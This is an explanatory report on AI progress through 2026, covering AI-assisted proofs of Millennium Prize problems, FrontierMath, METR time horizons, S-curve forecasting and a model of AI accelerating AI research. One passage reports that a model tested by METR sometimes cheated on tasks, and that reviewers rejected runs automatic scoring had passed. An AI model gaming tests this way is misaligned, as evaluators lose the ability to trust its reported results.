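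In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research questions. The questions were chosen because their answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

Some mathematicians thought the practical gain was still small. Daniel Litt guessed in his interview with Epoch AI that better literature search had raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two, about as much as earlier tools such as Google. He said that when he asked models for ideas on a deep open problem, the answers were almost always nonsense. He also suspected that enthusiasts were overstating their gains, as METR's programmers had done. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial on mathematicians, so it is unclear how much the average researcher gained. But both Ryu and Litt found some use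 for AI well before it could match a good mathematician.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is the clearest measure of capability over this period. Tier 4, its hardest part, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

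Progress looks much steadier in log-odds than in raw score, where 67 points of the gain came in the last eight months and look like a sudden leap. The odds of success rose about ninefold in the first six months and about 90-fold, or roughly nine times nine, in the next eight, with no sign of a flat stretch followed by a leap. Progress may have sped up a little, but Epoch revised the test in between, and near 100% a single problem changes the odds a great deal.

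The FrontierMath score was a poor guide to what would happen in research. An Epoch interviewer correctly suggested to Litt that models would probably saturate the benchmark by the end of the next year. Litt replied that this was not relevant to whether models could search for interesting new mathematics on their own.

### From one conjecture to hundreds of results

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to the standard of this one, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. Litt called the disproof the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far.

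By August, OpenAI had ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000 of computing at list prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, a number that reports of AI discoveries often omit. Tao had warned early in the year that the successes were scattered among many unreported failures.

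On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases for another 27%. The fully solved problems are about 6% of those attempted. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which are often easier for a computer to find. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

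Each result took on average about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro user, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000 with the failures included. That is far less than the cost of getting a person to write a paper for a top journal, which Litt and the entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu once agreed, for a bet, was about $100,000.

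The best-known result in the release was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on one vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had known only that these zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, minus a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together.

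Six weeks later Levent Alpöge and Claude solved the full Riemann hypothesis. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Experts had not expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Their surprise shows that they misjudged the pace, but not necessarily that capability jumped. Extrapolating from Olympiad gold in July 2025, First Proof in February and the Erdős result in May would have given them good reason to expect something large.

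### Which Millennium Prize problems AI has solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said that year that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By early December 2026, people had solved one of them, and AI, with some human direction, had solved two and half of a third.

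| Problem | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03, without AI |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Solved in September 2026 by OpenAI's agents, with a Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved in November 2026 by Alpöge and Claude, with a Lean proof |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | OpenAI's model proved existence, with a Lean proof; the mass gap is open |
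| Hodge conjecture | OpenAI's model proved a special case; the general case is open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open |
| P versus NP | Open |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. OpenAI's agents found a flow that breaks down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is at most about a century of combined running time, and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas between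 teams of agents, a role one of them compared to a bumble bee's. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version, which nobody outside their team had yet checked when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

Alpöge contributed more to the Riemann proof at the start than at the end. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account, in which he steered Claude toward combining two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He then guided it to the corresponding situation for the real problem, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him. This resembles the middle period in chess, when a person chose the direction and a machine out-calculated everyone. But the account is one participant's recollection, and nobody has tried to repeat the work without him.

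The Yang–Mills equations describe three of the four known forces of nature. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as sound mathematics and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model proved the first part, building on work that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished that proof by the 1990s. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

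The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for any of this. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the Riemann proof historic but said that reaching a rigorous human understanding of it would be arduous.

### Patel's reading

Dwarkesh Patel sees mathematics as a preview of other fields. In an essay quoted in Noahpinion, he writes that models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever people can check the answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He expects the same in AI research.

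The autumn's events support his view of how fast AI is improving. Two months after the Navier–Stokes result, Claude and Alpöge had solved a more famous problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes Gowers as saying that within the year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher.

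But Patel's two endpoints leave out the progress between them and exaggerate how weak AI was at the start. A model that couldn't add four-digit numbers could still be useful to mathematicians, who had calculators. Between 2023 and September 2026, AI found references, constructed examples, filled in lemmas, won Olympiad medals and helped Ryu prove a 42-year-old conjecture. AI did go from weak to superhuman at mathematics in three years, but it was useful before it became superhuman. Patel's rule that this change takes a few years also fits Go better than chess, where programmers using older methods needed 14 years to take their machines from master to champion.

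In 2023 Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought it would turn out to be one more benchmark, and Patel later conceded on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was right. Sanderson then said the implications of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would depend on the kind of proof. He thought a proof that connected existing fields would be little evidence that AI could do office work, since lack of knowledge is not what makes an AI a poor video editor. But if the AI built a whole new theory, he would be surprised if that much intelligence did not show up elsewhere in the economy.

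Mathematicians have not yet read enough of the Riemann proof to say which kind of proof it is. Epoch AI's November test on its own staff's tasks suggests that AI has not yet made similar progress in office work.

### Litt's case for lasting unevenness

Litt argued in early 2026 that professional mathematicians differ less in overall strength than in what they are good at, and that a very strong AI might be one more mathematician with unusual talents and blind spots. The few leading models also resembled each other, so they tended to solve the same problems. He told Epoch AI in an interview that models were weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, and that they could not "make friends" with a new mathematical object by playing with it over months. He had also seen no sign of them inventing theories or good definitions.

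Daniel Litt predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years, and that at most one would be solved in that time by any means. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being solved in the same period. Two Millennium problems were solved within a year, so his forecast for solutions by any means was wrong. Defenders could say that his forecast about autonomous solutions still holds, because OpenAI's researchers and Alpöge steered the AI. He also bet Besiroglu, at 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a similar cost. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

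The gaps he named also closed. The most striking result of the October release was in number theory, and the special case of the Hodge conjecture is in algebraic geometry. AI was better at some fields of mathematics than others, but its weak fields changed within months, so its weakness in a field was a poor reason to specialize there.

His explanation of where AI would help has held up better than his dates. He said that most open problems remain unsolved more for lack of attention than for lack of brilliance, because only about ten people may understand the statement of a given problem. Witten made a similar point about Yang–Mills in his remark about ten Balabans. The release of 372 results at three hours each is also what one would expect if few people had tried many of the open problems.

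The rest of Litt's case is that models struggle to choose questions and build theories, and he still thought so on 1 September 2026 (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). Later events have not contradicted this, since people posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the problems in OpenAI's set. The nearest counterexample is from October 2025, when AlphaEvolve, while searching for something else, wrote a program whose output contained large, highly regular structures that mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years. But it took five mathematicians to notice them and understand why they mattered. Tao also told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that he expected human–AI teams to dominate mathematics for a good while longer. Given how Litt's other forecasts fared, it would be rash to estimate how long that will be.

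### Why Lean may make mathematics unrepresentative

With Lean, specialists needed only a day to check a proof as long as Alpöge's. They also used separate tools to confirm that it proved the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians had already stated it in Lean's standard library.

Checking proofs this quickly makes an unreliable AI more useful. Suppose OpenAI's model had returned a plausible proof for each of its 4,000 problems, and about 6% of them were fully correct. If a referee needed a week to read each one, reading them all would take about 80 working years. Lean can pick out the correct proofs automatically, so a model that fails 94% of the time is still very useful. Fast checking also lets developers train the model on millions of attempts without paying anyone to mark them.

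Litt described what happens without such checks. In two months of autumn 2025 he counted 12 or 13 new papers on the Hodge conjecture, and all but one were nonsense, most of them apparently written by AI. Such papers used to take ten seconds to dismiss, but as the writing improved they took several minutes, because the mistakes were in the middle of a reasonable-looking argument. Checking most legal, medical and business work is closer to reading these papers than to checking a proof automatically in Lean.

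Chess, Go and formal mathematics also have unusually clear measures of success, which is partly why AI has surpassed people there. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* argued in December 2025 that AI will beat people at any task with sufficiently clear success criteria, and within a year its forecast for mathematics looked very good. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof, that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". We can't infer much from either claim about work whose success nobody can test quickly.

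A clear final result that is easy to check, such as a won game, lets developers train an AI to superhuman strength. Advice that experts can quickly verify makes an AI useful while it is still weak. Chess and mathematics had both, but Go had only the clear result, which probably explains why its period between weak and superhuman AI was so short. In work where neither results nor advice are easy to check, progress may be slower and imperfect tools less useful.

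Lean's guarantee also has limits inside mathematics. It certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still decide whether that statement says what they meant. The committee of physicists that reviewed the Yang–Mills proof found OpenAI's formal theorem a bit too weak at first to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version written in ordinary language.

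No program can yet judge whether a new concept is worth having. Sanderson's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed around 1770 that symmetry was the right way to think about solving equations, but he did not solve the problem he was working on. Évariste Galois developed the idea around 1830, and the French academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Mathematicians took about a century after Lagrange's insight to agree on the value of group theory. Training an AI only on rewards that arrive within hours would not have taught it to prefer Galois's idea to an ordinary proof of the same result.

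## Why progress forms S-curves, and why the ceiling is hard to see in advance

Every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-curve, as people who doubt forecasts of rapid AI progress often point out. This helps only if someone can say where the flattening will happen. AI will remain an assistant if its ceiling is below the level of skilled people, but it will pass human level while the curve is still steep if the ceiling is far above them. In chess, Go and theorem proving, AI passed the best people without stalling at their level.

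### How one method runs out

A logistic curve describes anything that grows by this rule:

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/K)

Here y is what a method has achieved so far, K is its ceiling, and k is its growth rate at the start. The factor y is there because early success attracts money, users and engineers, which speed up further progress. The factor in brackets is the share of possible gains that remains. When y is 1% of the ceiling, that share is 99% and growth is almost exponential. When y is half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is half what it was at the start, and at 90% of the ceiling it is a tenth.

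In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the example of an epidemic. Cases multiply as patients infect others, then the epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. Engineering progress also slows, because engineers make the easy, obvious improvements first, and each later one takes more work or gains less.

This could happen to reasoning models, which are language models that developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. If a developer starts by using 1% of its computing power for this training, it can increase the amount fiftyfold before the training takes up half the total. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total does. Gains would come quickly at first and then slow to the pace at which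 the developer buys chips. The percentages are invented, but any developer that starts small can make this rapid increase only once.

### Successive methods and the airspeed record

Alexander uses the world airspeed record as an example of one method taking over from another. As he understands it, the record went through three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits, and then a better type replaced it. Propeller aircraft, for instance, ran into trouble when the tips of their blades approached the speed of sound. The record therefore kept rising for much longer than it could have with any one type of engine.

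The airspeed record stopped rising in 1976 at about 3,500 km/h. The American SR-71 spy plane set it with engines that worked partly as ramjets at top speed. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but that speed did not count for the record because a bomber had to carry the X-15 into the air. Alexander thinks the record stalled because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. A forecaster in 1970 who understood engines perfectly would still have had to guess how much governments would pay for speed.

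A made-up example shows how methods that each flatten can add up to a steady climb. Suppose there are four methods, and each eventually multiplies a system's ability by ten along its own S-curve. The methods reach their midpoints in years 1, 3, 5 and 7. If a method's midpoint is m, it multiplies ability at time t by

1 + 9 / (1 + e^(−2(t − m)))

Multiplying the four factors together gives:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
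|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.1 | 19 | 189 | 1,846 | 8,907 | 9,977 |

Ability rises nine- or tenfold in each of the first three two-year periods, although the first method adds almost nothing after year 4. Because no new method follows, ability then rises less than fivefold in the next two years and 12% in the two after that. This slowdown is hard to predict from total ability in year 6, which would be only 2% higher if a fifth method were coming with its midpoint in year 9.

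*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a related theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Growth starts fast because every curve is rising at once, then loses one curve's contribution as each midpoint passes. It therefore slows in steps until it reaches a plateau. The made-up example behaves differently because each method adds almost nothing until its turn comes. A chain of S-curves therefore produces a steady exponential only if new methods keep arriving and each adds as much as the one before.

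### When the test flattens but the AI does not

Many charts of AI progress flatten simply because scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so the next model could gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it was. Near 100%, steady gains in log-odds barely show on a chart of raw scores.

An AI's test score can level off because it is nearing 100% or because the AI is improving more slowly. The score's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) help to separate the two cases. If the score approaches 100% while its log-odds keep rising at the old rate, the AI is still improving, and the score is flattening only because it is near its maximum. If the log-odds stop rising while the AI still gets answerable questions wrong, the AI itself has probably slowed. Faulty questions make this harder to judge because they lower the highest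 score an AI can reach.

Guessing inflates low scores, and the best achievable score can be below 100%. Epoch AI corrects for both problems on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. It subtracts the score that guessing would give, then divides by the difference between the best achievable score and the guessing score. If guessing gives 25% and the best achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. Without the correction, a model halfway up the usable range would seem to be past the middle.

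### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

Even a test with plenty of room left can give two different pictures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, rises roughly in a straight line within each period. METR's time horizons rise exponentially. Readers of the first chart see steady improvement, and readers of the second see an explosion, but the two formulas are nearly the same. Epoch's kind of index assumes that

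log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the difficulty of a question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in the place of θ and the logarithm of the task's length in the place of b. If ability goes up by the same amount every year, the logarithm of the horizon does too, so the horizon itself multiplies by the same factor every year.

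The exponential shape is still a finding about AI. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the trend, point out that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method does not force them to grow exponentially.

How large an improvement looks depends on the scale used to plot it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's figures as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours. The upgrade added 7.1 hours, more than all earlier AI research had, but this was about one and a third doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

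In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored higher still, and some commentators panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the ECI, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Requiring 80% success does shorten the model's horizon, from 17.4 hours to 3.1. But the 80% horizon grew about as fast as the 50% horizon, rising 3.8-fold from Opus 4.5 to the early Mythos Preview while the 50% horizon rose 3.6-fold.

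Measuring progress in hours helps a manager who wants to know how long a job an AI can take on, while an index helps someone comparing models across many tests, so neither is the one correct axis. Saying that progress is "accelerating" or "slowing down" means little without specifying the axis.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful comparison of trend lines. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

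Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five steepen over time, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date. None is an S-curve, so the study is much better at detecting a speed-up than a ceiling.

A curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain point and measured how badly it predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test.

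On three of the four measures, the pair of straight lines fit best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then a trend about two to three times as steep as before. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best and Epoch found no speed-up.

This looks like a new method taking over from an old one. It is also the closest these records come to a capability jump, although the measures had been rising steadily before it and did not leap past human level. Several steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not tell exactly how fast progress had become.

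WeirdML may differ because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

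The choice of tasks affects the measured speed of progress too. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The AIs had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Horizons still grew on the new tasks, doubling every 196 days since 2019 (with the earliest models' results carried over from the old set), every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

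### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Horizons that double faster and faster show no sign of a ceiling, but they don't rule one out. The next table compares two logistic curves with the same growth rate, k = 1, and a pure exponential in the last column. One logistic curve has a ceiling of 10 and its midpoint at time 0. The other has a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint at time ln 10, or about 2.3.

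| Time | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 21 | 27 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 42 | 74 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 67 | 201 |

The two S-curves differ by less than 5% three time units before the lower curve's midpoint, but sevenfold three units after it. To tell them apart before the midpoint, a forecaster would have to notice a gap of 12% two units before it or 32% one unit before it. METR's estimates are far too rough for that, since even its revised interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimated horizon to twice it. Estimates from several models together are more informative than one, but the lower curve still has to come close to half its ceiling before it clearly fits the data better.

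METR currently estimates that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, which makes one time unit about six months. A ceiling that will stop progress within a couple of years could therefore be almost invisible today.

METR has seen no slowing in its time horizons, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling, which is one reason METR does not fit a logistic curve.

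Forecasters can estimate a ceiling better if they understand what limits the process. Epidemiologists can estimate the ceiling of an outbreak from the number of people who can still catch the disease, long before cases slow down. Nobody can yet do this for AI. Alexander notes that forecasters know a good deal about data centre construction, less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and almost nothing about why larger models work better.

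### A forecast that AI would soon level off

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. METR had concluded that any such point was far in the future.

They offered this tentatively, writing that the data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

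Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the past data with about a twelfth of the average squared error of METR's exponential. But they measured the error in raw time, while METR fits the logarithm of time. In raw time, the longest horizons dominate the error. Underestimating GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes by a factor of ten adds less error than misjudging a two-hour horizon by 5%. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

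On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate at the inflection point is half what it was at the start, so horizons should take twice as long to double. METR's figures showed doubling times getting shorter, from 196 days over the whole period to 109 days since 2024, even on the older tasks that Ge and colleagues used. The S-curve matched recent horizon lengths in hours but not their percentage growth rate.

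It also implied a low ceiling. The best models measured around June 2025, at the inflection point, had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, and doubling that puts the ceiling between three and four hours. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at almost five hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the paper, but Ge and colleagues' list of models does not include it. Later models went further, on METR's corrected figures as Metavert tabulates them:

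| Model | Release | 50% horizon, hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

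All six estimates are above the implied ceiling, and for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview even the bottom of the interval is above it. The choice of models can easily create a false plateau. Someone who left out Anthropic's models would have seen estimates of 5.9, 6.4 and 5.7 hours over about three months and might have concluded that progress had stopped.

Ge and colleagues also built a more interesting model, which treats reasoning as a second technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

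horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own S-curve, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning part would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. On this account, exponential growth continues only if researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

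This second forecast was already too low before the date of its predicted plateau. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 53 minutes in November 2025, they would have reached about six hours by July 2026. The early Mythos Preview had reached about 17 hours by April. METR's newer tasks explain some of the gap, since they raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, but raising the forecast by the same percentage would bring it to only about nine hours.

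The paper's broader point is still sound. Researchers needed a new method to keep progress going after 2024, and they are not guaranteed to find another. But if the data cannot distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, they cannot date the S-curve's inflection point either. Ge and colleagues were more assertive in *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, whose title states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

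### Where METR's tasks ran out

METR's horizons cannot show whether progress slowed after July 2026, because its tasks had become too easy. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the AI fails. The January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert.

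When an AI nears the top of an ordinary test, its score stops just below 100%. But when an AI solves most of METR's long tasks, its time horizon becomes very uncertain, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches to more than 60 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "now nearly saturated." Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

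Cheating made the problem worse. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had passed. Some of the growth at the long end of the chart may therefore be due to cheating.

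On 20 November, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a general plateau in the summer of 2026. So does METR's estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

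Results were weaker on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because the answers are hard to judge.

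Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon (the length of task AI completes 80% of the time) grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is consistent with METR's results on judgement. Training that rewards checkable answers could be on the steep part of its S-curve for programming and mathematics while helping much less with other kinds of work.

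### Whether a trend lasts about as long again

Alexander proposes that people who don't know what limits a trend use Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 the law predicted about seven more years. He puts the chance that the era ends within two years at 22%.

The figure follows from one assumption, that people are equally likely to be looking at any moment of the trend's life. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least b more is

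a / (a + b)

With a = 7 and b = 2, the formula gives 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of an end within two years, so Alexander's arithmetic is right. With b = 7 the chance is exactly half, so the median is seven more years. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite, because the chance of lasting a very long time shrinks too slowly.

The answer depends on the starting date. If we count from GPT-1, which Alexander also mentions and dates to 2017, the trend is nine years old and the rule gives it an 18% chance of ending within two more years. But Epoch AI found that a steeper trend began with reasoning models in late 2024. By mid-2026 that trend was about a year and three quarters old, so the rule gives it a 53% chance of ending within two years. Both estimates could be right, since the longer trend can continue after one method is exhausted if another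 replaces it.

The rule at least guards against a common mistake, in which forecasters know that a trend must bend eventually and assume it will bend at once. Alexander's leading example is Ge and colleagues' S-curve. He also points to United Nations forecasts that kept predicting an end to the fall in birth rates, and to World Energy Outlook forecasts that kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off. But Alexander picked cases in which the trend continued. In 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for about 70 years, and the rule would have given it an even chance of rising for another 70, but nobody has broken it since.

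One such failure does not refute the rule, which is expected to be right only on average. For a trend that lasts 70 years, it predicts too early an end during the first 35 and too late an end during the last 35. A bigger weakness is that it wrongly assumes people look at trends at random moments. Most people now studying AI's progress began after it had become impressive, so they are probably looking later in its life than the rule supposes, which would make the chance of an early end higher than 22%.

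## What changes when AI speeds up AI research

Progress through a series of S-curves continues only if researchers keep finding new methods. If AI does part of that research, new methods may come sooner, and the better AI that results can speed up the search for the next one. This compounding could make gradual progress sudden. It could also fade, because each improvement in AI tends to take more research than the one before.

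### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. Let efficiency be the amount of research those chips can do in a year, and let r, the returns to research, be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

To double efficiency again, the AI has to multiply the total research by 2^(1/r), but it now works twice as fast as it did one doubling ago. Each doubling therefore takes

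2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, done at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. If r is 1, it needs twice as much research at twice the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, it needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long.

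The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years to become 8 times as efficient | Years to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 1,023 |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is 3.4 years for r = 2 and about 23 years for r = 1.07. The formula then gives an infinite result, which is why people call this case an explosion. But a sudden leap needs r to be well above 1, because an r just above 1 makes little difference for a long time. At r = 1.07, the AI becomes eight times as efficient only about seven weeks sooner than it would under plain exponential growth.

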